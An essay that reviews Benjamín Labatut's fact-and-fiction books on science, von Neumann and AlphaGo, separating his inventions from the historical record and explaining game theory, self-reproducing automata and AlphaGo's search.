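# Benjamín Labatut on von Neumann, AlphaGo and machine intelligence

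## When We Cease to Understand the World and Labatut's mixing of fact and invention (2020 to 2022)

Benjamín Labatut (born 1980) is a Chilean writer who mixes the documented lives of scientists and mathematicians with invented scenes. In *The Elementary Particles of Benjamín Labatut*, Guerrero (2022) follows his career from a story collection, *La Antártica empieza aquí* (2010), through *Después de la luz* (2016), a book of fragments on science, religion and the origin of the universe. Neither book found many readers, but *Un verdor terrible* (2020) did. Its English translation, *When We Cease to Understand the World*, came out in Britain in 2020 and in the United States in 2021. The International Booker Prize judges shortlisted it, and Barack Obama put it on his summer reading list. Labatut then published two short essays as *The Stone of Madness* (2021), followed by *The MANIAC* (2023),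 which is about computers and artificial intelligence.

Although the 2020 book is not about AI, Labatut developed the idea there that he would later apply to AI, that science can keep yielding power after people have stopped understanding it. He also developed a way of writing that makes it hard to tell how much of the evidence for that idea is real.

### How the book is built

The first of the book's five pieces, "Prussian Blue", follows a chemical through three centuries of history that leave a novelist little to add. *The Quantum Chaos of Literature* (2025), a review in The New York Review of Books, retraces that history. An alchemist trying to brew an elixir of life accidentally produced a blue pigment, from which Carl Wilhelm Scheele obtained cyanide in 1782. The German chemist Fritz Haber later worked on cyanide pesticides, and that work led to Zyklon B, the gas of the Nazi extermination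 camps. Haber had also found how to draw nitrogen from the air for fertiliser, which feeds a large part of humanity, and had organised the chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915. He was of Jewish descent and died in 1934, before the Nazis used Zyklon B on members of his own family.

"Schwarzschild's Singularity" is about Karl Schwarzschild, the astronomer who solved Einstein's equations of general relativity while serving on the Russian front. "The Heart of the Heart" is about the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. The title novella, about half the book, covers the founding of quantum mechanics. The book ends with "The Night Gardener", a short story set in Chile.

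In the acknowledgments Labatut calls the book "a work of fiction based on real events" and adds that "the quantity of fiction grows throughout". He writes there that "Prussian Blue" has a single fictional paragraph, and he told The Booker Prizes that it comes to six lines, but he does not say which. A reviewer for Full Stop places them at the end of the piece, where Haber leaves a letter to his wife. In it he confesses to a terrible guilt over his nitrogen rather than the gas. He fears the nitrogen has so enriched the earth that plants will one day smother everything else alive. The book's original Spanish title, roughly "a terrible greenness", comes from this invented letter.

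Labatut told Dahn (2022), in *Author Q&A*, an interview for Physics Today, that he first wrote the whole book as nonfiction and found it was not enough. He told The Booker Prizes that he added more invention as he went because the ideas get more abstract, so the reader needs more help, and because no document records what a discovery felt like from the inside.

The gradient is only a rough guide. The Schwarzschild piece comes second, where a reader who trusts the acknowledgments would still expect mostly fact, but Labatut told Dahn that it "reads like nonfiction, but it's absolutely fiction". The historical Schwarzschild sent Einstein his solution and died without knowing that it described what physicists now call black holes, whereas Labatut's character knows and is tormented by it. He wonders whether millions of human minds, pressed together for a single end, might collapse in the same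 way. Guerrero remarks that the fear came true within twenty years, but in 2020 Labatut already knew what had happened in Germany in the 1930s.

### Heisenberg on Heligoland

Labatut's mixing of fact and invention is clearest in his account of the German physicist Werner Heisenberg's stay on Heligoland, a small island in the North Sea, in June 1925. Heisenberg was 23 and had gone there to escape hay fever.

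Physicists at the time described an electron in an atom as if it moved on an orbit, writing its position as a sum of regular oscillations. Nobody could observe such an orbit. What they could observe was the light an atom gives off when it passes from one permitted energy state to another. Heisenberg therefore dropped the orbit, as *Quantum Uncertainty and Particle Trajectories* (2026) explains, and put in its place an array of numbers with one entry for each pair of states. The arrays have an odd property: multiplying A by B can give a different result from multiplying B by A. Heisenberg did not know that mathematicians already had a name for such things. Max Born recognised them as matrices, and Born and Pascual Jordan then developed the theory in that form. For position q and momentum p the central rule is

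qp − pq = iħ

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and i is the square root of −1.

The story's romantic night of sleepless discovery comes from Heisenberg himself. In a memoir published in English in 1971, he recalled being too excited to sleep and climbing a rock at the southern tip of the island to wait for the sun. The American Institute of Physics considers this version "dubious at best". Evidence from the time confirms that he stayed about ten days, but not how much he got done. Heisenberg also warned in the memoir's preface that he was not giving an accurate record of every detail.

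Labatut adds invented scenes to the memoir's account. His Heisenberg gets lost in fog, falls into a fever and sees the people on the promenade burning, girls with their pigtails alight. The poets Goethe and Hafez visit his sickroom in an obscene episode. He feels his brain split in two, solves "the final matrix" and runs about shouting "Unobservable! Unimaginable! Unthinkable!" until he has woken the hotel. Later, in Copenhagen, a stranger in a bar makes him swallow a drugged drink and demands to know when we ceased to understand the world. Guerrero identifies the stranger as the critic Walter Benjamin, who did spend time in Denmark, though he and Heisenberg were there about ten years apart. Under the drug Heisenberg sees specks of light that seem to jump from place to place without crossing the space between. This leads him to the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's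 position and momentum can both be fixed. He is then surrounded by figures made of ash, who are the dead of Hiroshima, though the scene is set eighteen years before the bombing.

Nobody will mistake the ash figures for biography, but readers could mistake the matrices for it. Labatut's Heisenberg solves matrices on the island, alone and delirious, whereas the real Heisenberg did not recognise them as matrices until colleagues told him. *The Novel is All That is the Case*, a review in Literary Matters, notes that Labatut leaves Born out, though the physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks Born may have been the theory's real architect. The uncertainty principle doesn't need a drug to explain it, since it follows mathematically from the rule above. These changes all support the book's thesis by replacing the people who understood the theory with a man who does not know how he did it.

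Adam Mars-Jones makes a related complaint in *Quantum Influencers*, in the London Review of Books, the harshest of these reviews. If Heisenberg receives accurate visions of 1945, the future is already fixed, and the case he later makes against Einstein's determinism fails. Reading the visions as Labatut's irony, visible only to the reader, only partly answers this complaint, because Labatut has Heisenberg see them and hide them from his mentor, Niels Bohr.

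### Power without understanding

Quantum mechanics is nonetheless Labatut's best case for his idea. He told Dahn that after a century there is "still no real understanding" of the wavefunction, the mathematical object Erwin Schrödinger used to describe a quantum system. In an *Interview with Benjamín Labatut* about the German edition, he said that it also underlies computers, mobile phones and the internet. Both statements are fair. Physicists calculate with the wavefunction very accurately but still disagree about what it represents.

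Labatut uses "understanding" in two senses without distinguishing them. One is knowing what a theory predicts, and the other is having an agreed picture of the reality behind the predictions. An engineer who designs a transistor has only the first, yet transistors still behave predictably. A technology whose makers could not foresee its behaviour would be much more alarming, but quantum mechanics is not an example of this.

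Labatut moves from physics to pure thought with Grothendieck, who rebuilt large parts of mathematics at a very high level of abstraction. Grothendieck was looking for what Labatut calls "the heart of the heart", a hidden source common to many different mathematical objects, but he abandoned this work at the height of his career. In Labatut's telling, time in Vietnam and Algeria and then the French protests of 1968 persuaded him that his work made him complicit in new weapons, and he ended as a hermit in a mountain village. Labatut has him say that physicists with "a fistful of equations", not generals, split the atoms over Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Because the book mixes fact and invention, the quotation marks around his words don't establish that he said them.

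Late in life, Grothendieck said he was keeping away from people to protect them from his discovery, according to a mathematician who reached him. He spoke of "the shadow of a new horror". This is weak support for a thesis about science, because he never explained what the horror was, the report is second-hand, and in the interview about the German edition Labatut names Grothendieck as the one person in the book who suffers real madness. The episode does show a fear that a discovery might be dangerous before anyone has found a use for it.

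"The Night Gardener" states the fear outright. In a Chilean mountain town where someone has been poisoning dogs with cyanide, the narrator meets a man who gardens after dark because the plants are asleep then. The gardener had been a promising mathematician until he came across Grothendieck's work and, like Grothendieck, gave up mathematics. He had come to believe that mathematics, more than nuclear weapons, computers, biological warfare or the climate, was changing the world, and that within a couple of decades "we would simply not be able to grasp what being human really meant".

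That is a larger claim than any in the Haber chapter. Haber's chemistry was well understood, and the horror lay in what people did with it. The gardener thinks understanding itself is failing. He offers no argument, and because Labatut invented him, his opinion isn't evidence either, although Labatut expressed the same opinion in his own name the following year.

The opening essay of *The Stone of Madness*, published in Spanish as *La piedra de la locura* (Labatut, 2021), starts from a story by H. P. Lovecraft. The story's narrator thinks it merciful that people cannot connect everything they know, and expects that piecing the sciences together will drive us mad or into a new dark age. Labatut contrasts Lovecraft with the mathematician David Hilbert, who told an audience in Königsberg in 1930 that no problem lies beyond science, and that we must know and shall know. The sentence most often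 attached to the essay, that the price of knowledge is the loss of understanding, comes from the publisher's jacket copy. Labatut's own version, in an extract from the Italian edition, *La pietra della follia*, is more extravagant. He writes that what we know grows at the speed of light, while what we do not understand grows at "the speed of darkness", meaning exponentially. He compares humanity to a mad god with absolute power over a world it can neither govern nor comprehend.

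No measurement supports the word "exponentially", and the mathematics Labatut relies on is questionable. DeBaser, a review site, quotes his summary of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which ended Hilbert's hope. Gödel showed that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the English rendering is fair, Labatut adds that the same rules let one prove both a statement and its opposite. This is wrong, because such a system would be inconsistent and Gödel's theorems concern consistent ones. Gödel's result also added to human understanding by showing mathematicians exactly where a limit lies and why. That is hard to reconcile with the picture of a species that gains power and loses its grasp of meaning.

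### Franklin's objection

Ruth Franklin reviewed *When We Cease to Understand the World* for The New Yorker in September 2021. She admired Labatut's cunning but found something "questionable, even nightmarish" in the project. Delacourt's *A Cautionary Tale on the Perils of Asking Too Many Questions?* (2022) quotes the review's central passage. Franklin wrote that people in American politics were already denying even scientific fact, Labatut's own material. She asked whether it was responsible for a novelist or a historian "to pay so little attention to the line between" fact and fiction. She also asked how we are to find words for the things we know to be true if nobody can tell fact from fiction.

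Labatut gave his broadest answer in an August 2022 interview, Louisiana Channel's *Benjamín Labatut*: "Anything that comes out of a writer is fiction." He means that people use fiction to give reality a human shape, that perception already contains a good deal of it, and that nonfiction writers are naive to think they do without it. When Nowakowski asked him directly about responsibility, in *Benjamín Labatut*, he replied, "I'm not a history writer," and said he has the same responsibility as every writer, to beauty and to truth.

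In *Benjamín Labatut Will Not Be Profiled*, the critic Adam Dalva sides with Labatut, answering Franklin that making art of this quality is itself a responsible act. Dalva also telephoned John von Neumann's daughter, Marina von Neumann Whitman, whose voice Labatut had invented for a chapter of *The MANIAC*. She did not feel violated, but she said she had to sort out what was based on reality and what was not, which she was better placed to do than almost any other reader.

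The claim that all writing is fiction is too broad, because Labatut himself distinguishes fact from invention. He counts six invented lines in "Prussian Blue", says his first draft was nonfiction, and assured Dalva that the small specific details in his books are "usually absolutely real". He knows what he invented but has chosen not to show readers which parts those are.

Labatut and Dalva have the better case on the visions. No record exists of what went on in Heisenberg's head, so the burning crowds contradict nothing, and no reader will cite Goethe's visit to the sickroom as history. Franklin is more persuasive about inventions that could pass for fact, as with Haber's letter, Schwarzschild's dread of black holes and the matrices on Heligoland. A warning at the back of the book that the fiction "grows" does not help readers identify them. Her worry is also justified without reference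 to the politics of 2021. The AIP complains that far too many writers have accepted Heisenberg's firsthand but embellished account of the island as fact.

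## The MANIAC on John von Neumann and the idea of a thinking machine (2023)

*The MANIAC*, the first book Labatut wrote in English, applies the same mixture of fact and fiction to the history of computers. It has three parts. "Paul or the Discovery of the Irrational" is a short life of the Austrian physicist Paul Ehrenfest. "John or the Mad Dreams of Reason" is more than two hundred pages about John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and whose computer design most later machines have followed. "Lee or the Delusions of Artificial Intelligence" is about Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. The book is named after the MANIAC computer, which did calculations for hydrogen bombs at Los Alamos.

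Ehrenfest's story is the first warning. *Prisoners of Logic*, a long review of the book in Dispatches, says quantum mechanics dismayed him because it replaced physical intuition with "brute-force artillery" and was training his students to be human calculators. In September 1933, with his career failing and Hitler in power, he shot his disabled fifteen-year-old son and then himself. Labatut told Publishers Weekly that Ehrenfest is the figure closest to his heart, because Ehrenfest saw that physicists who had given up on understanding were on "an incredibly dangerous road".

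This is the thesis of the earlier book, but Labatut now applies it to machines. He writes that a "profoundly inhuman form of intelligence" was taking shape, indifferent to what people most need. The Millions' *The Truthful Distortions of 'The MANIAC'* (2024) attributes these words to Ehrenfest and presents him as a man who foresaw AI. They read more like Labatut's narration, written with ninety years of hindsight. Ehrenfest's known troubles were physics, money, the Nazis and the care of his son.

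### Why von Neumann never speaks

Fourteen people who knew von Neumann narrate the middle part in turn, among them his two wives, his daughter Marina, his school friend Eugene Wigner and the physicist Richard Feynman. All were real people, but Labatut made up most of what they say. Von Neumann has no chapter of his own. "Monsters and gods should not be given a voice," Labatut told Dalva, adding that a single narrator has too much authority. He described the chorus to Publishers Weekly as "ghosts speaking around the grave" and said that monsters lose their power when you see them up close. He agreed with the interviewer that von Neumann works like the shark in *Jaws*.

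The device is effective, but because we see von Neumann only through people who cannot keep up with him, he is bound to look like an alien intelligence. The real von Neumann explained himself at length, often in plain English, and his own texts give a rather different impression.

### From Hilbert to the hydrogen bomb

The story begins with David Hilbert's programme, the attempt to rest all of mathematics on one set of axioms and prove that they never lead to a contradiction. Von Neumann joined it as a young man. In 1930, at a conference in Königsberg, he heard Kurt Gödel announce the result that ended the programme. In Labatut's telling, the result destroys von Neumann's faith in reason, though not his skill at using it. Simon (2023) describes the consequence in *Nightmares of Reason*: Gödel went mad, while von Neumann chose "not the sanitarium but the Pentagon".

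The line is good, but its psychology is doubtful. Gödel proved that mathematics has limits, not that anything is permitted, and von Neumann kept using work of this kind. In his later theory of machines, he borrowed openly from Alan Turing, who had invented his universal computing machine to settle another of Hilbert's questions.

Feynman then takes over for Los Alamos, where von Neumann worked out the height at which the atomic bombs would do most damage. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) with him, describes game theory. Its founding result, which von Neumann proved in 1928, concerns two players where one's gain is exactly the other's loss. Let a<sub>ij</sub> be what the first player wins when he makes choice i and his opponent makes choice j, and let each player choose at random with probabilities p and q. Then

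max<sub>p</sub> min<sub>q</sub> Σ p<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> q<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>q</sub> max<sub>p</sub> Σ p<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> q<sub>j</sub>

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee himself on average, and the right side is the least the second player can hold him to. Since they are equal, each player has a strategy that remains best even if the opponent knows it. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each option a third of the time.

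Labatut's Morgenstern is rightly uneasy about this. He points out that the proof covers only two players with directly opposed goals, a situation seldom found in life. The two sides in a nuclear standoff don't fit that description, because both would lose a war. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any nuclear strategy is the rational one, whatever prestige it lent to the people who recommended such strategies.

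The book then turns to the MANIAC computer, whose predecessor, the ENIAC, calculated artillery tables for the US Army at five hundred multiplications a second. According to The New York Review of Books, the first full calculation on the MANIAC showed that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and the programmers, who had no security clearance, knew the equations but not what they were for. This is a striking picture of people calculating without understanding, but the cause was secrecy, and the physicists who set the problem knew what it meant.

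### A machine that builds a copy of itself

In "Ghosts in the Machine", the last section of the von Neumann part, the biologist Sydney Brenner describes von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata. The theory is von Neumann's most original idea about machines and life, and it is quite precise. Nils Aall Barricelli, who tried to breed digital life, also appears in the section and complains bitterly about von Neumann.

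He set it out in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, starting from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Any maker, it seems, must be more complicated than its product, since it needs a full plan of the product as well as the means to carry out the plan. If so, machines that built machines would get simpler with every generation. But animals and plants reproduce without getting simpler, and over evolutionary time they have become more complicated.

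Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut. He gave it three working units and a stored description:

- The constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order, then attaches a description to the new machine and cuts it loose.
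- The description, written φ(X) for a machine X, is a chain of parts in which a side piece stands for 1 and its absence for 0.

*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of such machines, calls the three units simply the building, copying and control units. None of them can reproduce on its own. The trick is to give the three together a description of themselves, so that the whole machine is

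(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The controller first has the copier copy the description. It then has the constructor build a new A + B + C from one of the copies. Finally, it attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it. In von Neumann's version, the constructor uses up the description it reads, so the process needs three descriptions: one to build from, one for the offspring, and one for the parent to keep if it is to reproduce again.

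The machine has to use the description both as instructions to follow and as an object to duplicate. If it only followed the instructions, it would build an A + B + C with no description attached, and that offspring could not reproduce. Putting the description into the plan doesn't help, because the plan would then have to contain a plan of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. The copier avoids this regress because it can duplicate a chain of any length without interpreting it. Von Neumann also considered having the machine examine and copy its own body directly, but a working machine, unlike a static description, might react to being probed and change during the examination.

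Living cells do something very similar with DNA, which they both translate into proteins and copy for their descendants. Von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The real Brenner explains it in much the same way in an interview for Web of Stories, so here Labatut chose a narrator who had thought about the subject.

Von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which could be any machine. The automaton then makes D as a by-product, and a random error in D's part of the description passes to later generations, like a mutation. Errors in the parts for A, B or C usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. He concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while above that level the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself.

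That sentence comes closer to the fear in *The MANIAC* than anything Labatut invented. But von Neumann warned that it would stay vague until somebody defined complexity properly. He claimed to settle whether a machine can reproduce, but gave only a partial answer on whether machines can evolve towards greater efficiency. Reproduction also isn't the same as thinking, since bacteria can reproduce. The design wasn't a practical threat either. Pesavento reports in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that he and R. Nobili were the first to implement it, in 1994, as a computer simulation with slightly extended rules.

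### Brains, machines and control

In the same lectures von Neumann compared computers with the brain. By his rough figures, the brain had about ten billion nerve cells, around a million times the number of vacuum tubes in a large computer of the day, but each tube worked some five thousand times faster than a nerve cell. Dividing the first ratio by the second, he put the brain ahead by a factor of about two hundred. He thought even this understated the brain's advantage, because what a system can do depends on the connections between its parts, and the number of connections grows faster than the number of parts.

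He returned to the comparison at the end of his life. Early in 1955, Yale invited him to give its Silliman Lectures, as his widow Klára recalls in a preface that MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* reproduces. He never finished the manuscript, which came out after his death as *The Computer and the Brain*. It describes the computer, then the brain, and ends with language. He thought the statistical pattern of signals carries the meaning in the nervous system, whereas in a computer the exact position of every symbol matters. He called human languages largely a historical accident and suggested that mathematics might also be a historical accident, a secondary language built on whatever the brain really uses. The closing passage is titled *The Language of the Brain Not the Language of Mathematics*.

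The step from there to thinking machines is longer than The New York Review of Books suggests, because von Neumann himself argued that the brain's language is not the language of mathematics. A machine could be extremely good at mathematics and still tell us little about how people think.

Von Neumann (1955) set out his views on control in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for Fortune magazine. He argued that the world was running out of room. Faster technology had always spread its effects over a larger area, and that area was now the whole earth. His examples were nuclear weapons, automation and deliberate changes to the climate. He expected computers to take over much industrial control and planning, but as instruments that people would use.

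Von Neumann wrote that technology is neutral and gives people means of control for any purpose. He still considered the danger intrinsic, because the most useful techniques are also the most destabilising, and nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". He thought bans would fail for the same reason. They would need a world authority so effective that its existence would mean the underlying problem had already disappeared. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and recommended a long series of small, correct decisions, which would take patience, flexibility and intelligence. The essay is bleak, but it doesn't fit the image of von Neumann as a childish god.

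### The book beside the record

Labatut has Feynman speak of weapons with a will of their own. Feynman was at Los Alamos, but Labatut invented the testimony, so the line can't be attributed to him without a source outside the book. The idea also conflicts with the Fortune essay, in which tools are neutral and the trouble comes from how people and governments use them.

Von Neumann probably did not coin "mutually assured destruction", although the Publishers Weekly review and Plough's *Maniacal Visions* (2023) both say he did, without giving a source. Most accounts credit the phrase to Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, in the 1960s, after von Neumann's death. The idea also fits von Neumann badly, because it relies on a stable balance of terror, and in 1955 he saw "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium" between the superpowers. Labatut's Marina asks her dying father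 how he could calmly contemplate killing hundreds of millions of people in a first strike, which is a different policy from deterrence.

In the book's most quotable passage on AI, someone asks the dying von Neumann what a machine would need in order to think. He replies that it would have to grow on its own, learn to use language freely, and play, like a child. The Millions retells this as an event in his life, but his texts from the period discuss component counts, errors, memory and notation instead. The comparison to a child is closer to Turing, who proposed in 1950 that one might build a simple machine and educate it. At the end of the von Neumann part, Labatut rewrites the Fortune essay and has von Neumann compare technology to a spider's web. The same reviewer is more careful here and notes that the words are not von Neumann's.

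Labatut departs furthest from the historical record in his account of von Neumann's death. Von Neumann died of cancer at 53 in Walter Reed hospital, under guard in case he gave away secrets. He had become a Catholic in 1930, and a Benedictine monk, Father Anselm Strittmatter, attended him. According to the New York Review of Books, he had told Marina that Catholicism was a hard religion to live in but the best one to die in. In the book, Wigner finds him drunk and sobbing as he struggles to put on tefillin, the leather straps of Jewish prayer. Later a military aide hears von Neumann scream while attached to a huge machine, and sees his body wheeled out with blackened skin. Labatut told Dalva that he gets as close as he can to reality and then steps back to ask what "should have happened", a method he calls "apocryphalism".

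Marina von Neumann Whitman told Dalva that she did not feel violated by the portrait. She was startled that Labatut knew about a piece of graph paper she had carried in her pocket as a girl, which isn't in her memoir. She complained that he had her say "hubby", a word she would never have used. The complaint is minor, but it shows how Labatut presents real details, like the graph paper, in a voice he invented.

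### The critics

Becca Rothfeld, in The Washington Post, praised the book as both a historical novel and a philosophical work, "of dark, eerie and singular beauty", though she found its many narrators hard going. Sam Byers, in The Guardian, considered the number of narrators the main fault. He thought their voices were too alike and that Labatut had put too many years into too few pages. Alun David made a similar complaint in The Jewish Chronicle, under a headline about huge ideas spread too thin, and called the thought and style clichéd. The reviewer for Dispatches made an exception for Klára, who locks her husband out of his study, threatens to burn his papers, and is one of the few narrators who doesn't treat him as a god.

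Simon defends the book by reading it as a history of AI rather than a biography of von Neumann. He traces the idea of a thinking machine back to the Brazen Head, a talking metal head that legend credits to the medieval friar Roger Bacon, and thinks Labatut is arguing that logic becomes madness when pushed far enough. This reading explains why Ehrenfest and Lee Sedol belong in the same book, but it doesn't make the argument sound. Nuclear strategy may have been reckless because its premises were wrong, and correcting them takes better reasoning.

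In *Benjamin Labatut, The MANIAC*, the historian Alma Steingart objects to the book's portrait of science. She respects Labatut's research and his gift for explaining mathematics, but thinks he reduces the other scientists to sidekicks of a lone genius. She also points out that mathematicians are no more prone to mental illness than doctors or plumbers. This undermines a pattern Labatut relies on heavily, in which people who reach the limits of reason lose their minds.

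The New York Review of Books reviewer placed the book among mad-scientist stories, in which every discovery brings some loss, and suspected that readers enjoy them partly as consolation for not being geniuses. He admired the scene with the tefillin, but he knew Wigner's actual memoir, which has none of this poetry, and he kept stopping to work out whose words he was reading.

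## The MANIAC on Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo

The last part of *The MANIAC* replaces the invented testimony with a third-person narrator, who spends some eighty pages on the five games of Go that Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, played against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. Picciano, in the blog post *New Book*, notes that these pages never mention von Neumann. Readers have to work out for themselves that the inhuman intelligence of the first two parts has arrived in the form of AlphaGo.

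### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by filling every empty point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The board allows roughly 10<sup>170</sup> positions, far too many for a computer to search. Chess also has too many, but a chess program can at least count the pieces to estimate roughly who is ahead. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value may depend on others far across the board. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that Go would be harder for computers than chess, because its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious". Until 2015 the best programs played like good amateurs.

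AlphaGo learned to judge moves and positions, a skill nobody could write down as rules. According to Google DeepMind, it used two neural networks, a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that predicts the winner. The company first trained the policy network to imitate strong players, using about 30 million moves from games on an internet server. It then had the program play against versions of itself and reinforced choices that led to wins.

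A search combined the two networks. For each move a in a position s, the program recorded how often it had tried the move, N, and how well the move had turned out on average, Q. It explored the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a))

where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and c sets how widely the program explores. The second term favours moves that look likely but that the program has barely tried. It shrinks with every try, so a move has to earn further attention through its results. At each new position the program combined the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game, and used the score to update Q for the moves that led there. It finally played the move it had explored most.

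AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half rather than an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. This is why commentators thought some of its moves were slack.

### Move 37 and move 78

Lee expected to win all five games, or four at worst, but he lost the first. In the second, AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, unusually far from the edge. Almost all the commentators said no human would play it. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers found the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply and went on to lose the game. He said he had thought of AlphaGo as a probability calculator, but this move had changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

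The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was. The policy network rated the move very unlikely, but the search kept getting good results from it, so the program departed from its own model of human habit. Such a move can reasonably be called original, and Lee could call it that while still believing that probability calculation produced it.

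By the fourth game Lee had lost the match. With move 78 he wedged a white stone into the centre, and the Chinese champion Gu Li called it a divine move. AlphaGo answered badly, though it still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent. The estimate fell sharply a few moves later, and the program resigned after a run of poor moves. In Labatut's telling, AlphaGo's team found that the program had given this move, too, odds of 1 in 10,000.

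The formula above suggests why the same odds had opposite effects. Good results made up for move 37's low P, but the low P of Lee's move 78 probably kept the search from examining it enough to discover the danger. David Ormerod, who analysed the game at the time, also blamed the search for overlooking an important line. Lee lost the fifth game and the match, four to one.

### Labatut and the documentary

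According to The Millions, Labatut has named Greg Kohs's documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) as one of his sources. The book blog Booktrek (2025) says that the film also gave this part its structure and the word "delusions", and calls some of the writing a "reshoot". DeepMind's team used "delusions" for positions the program confidently misjudged, so the part's title, "Lee or the Delusions of Artificial Intelligence", has an exact technical meaning as well as an ominous one. The film is suspenseful too. Kohs had won an Emmy for his work at NFL Films, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* (2017) praised him for bringing the same drama to Go.

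Labatut's account of the events is mostly accurate, including some of its strangest details. The Korea Baduk Association did give AlphaGo its highest rank for "sincere efforts" to master Go. His religious language needs more careful reading. In the book, a champion shouts "The hand of God!" at move 78. Go players commonly use that phrase, like "divine move", for a brilliant play, but it sounds theological in a novel where mathematicians keep approaching the mind of God.

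Labatut still invents, but mainly when describing Lee's thoughts. For his Lee, Go is "like breathing", something he cannot stop doing. That may well be true, but a camera could not record it. The narrator accurately says that AlphaGo "knew no self-doubt" and "cared not for style or beauty", but this describes the program as a person who lacks something, which makes it seem colder than it is, since it has no feelings to suppress. The narrator also says it was "as if Lee Sedol had just won a victory for our entire species". Lee had refused that role in defeat, saying during the match that he had lost but mankind had not.

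Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, appears as a childhood chess prodigy who devoted his life to building intelligence instead. He and Lee are more ordinary than Labatut's von Neumann. Both are alive and give interviews, which leaves Labatut less room to invent. *The MANIAC* becomes less fictional towards the end, unlike *When We Cease to Understand the World*, which becomes more fictional as it goes on.

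### Why the book ends with AlphaZero

Labatut closes with Lee's retirement in November 2019 and with AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned without human games. When he retired, Lee said that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

AlphaZero starts with only the rules and plays at random. One network gives both the move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result. The program plays itself, using a search to choose each move, and the search usually chooses better than the network alone. Training then moves p towards the search's choices, π, and v towards the real result, z, by reducing

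(z − v)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub>

plus a small penalty on large network weights. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better games to learn from. DeepMind's first program of this kind, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by a hundred games to none in 2017. AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well.

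Denis, in *“The Maniac” by Benjamin Labatut*, observes that AlphaGo's win had already cast doubt on the proverbs handed down by generations of players, and that the program became stronger without "the baggage of human experience". This is the most unsettling idea in the chapter, because it implies that a mind beyond ours might have no use for what we know. It also fits the middle part of the book, where the dying von Neumann says a thinking machine would have to play like a child. AlphaZero spends nearly all its time playing, and like the more complex of von Neumann's self-reproducing automata, it can produce a successor better than itself.

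The method depends on particular features of Go. Dean describes a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss, so a program can play millions of games and learn who won each one without human judgment. We have no such rules for judging a medical diagnosis or a peace treaty. AlphaZero showed that a machine can do without human knowledge where the rules determine whether it succeeded, which is a much narrower claim than the book's ending suggests.

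### Lee and Go since 2016

Lee's retirement was less straightforward than the end of the novel makes it look. He had announced in 2013 that he would retire within three years and move to the United States to promote Go. A month after retiring in 2019, he played three games against the Korean program HanDol, winning one with a two-stone head start and losing the other two. But Labatut did not exaggerate how hard losing to AlphaGo hit Lee, who told The New York Times in 2024 that losing to AI had meant his "entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

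Lee has since become more hopeful. In *8 years later*, an article for Google's blog, Lee (2024) wrote that players around the world were using AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas. In April 2026, Hassabis presented him with a plaque at a Google event in Seoul (The Korea Times, 2026, *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match*). That August, Lee described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI and said there was no need to panic (연, 2026, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*). By September, he was saying that Go shows how quickly people improve when they learn from AI (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화*). He called the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo, now the world's best player, the difference between heaven and earth.

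Lee said some of this at technology events, where optimism is expected. But he also said, as 서울신문 reported in *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), that AI has widened the gap between the top professionals and the rest, because the best players use it more effectively.

Other evidence supports the claim that people improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions became better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviews in *go lives*, thinks programs have made top players more creative but have given weaker ones a bad habit of treating the game as an answer sheet. Online cheating is also common.

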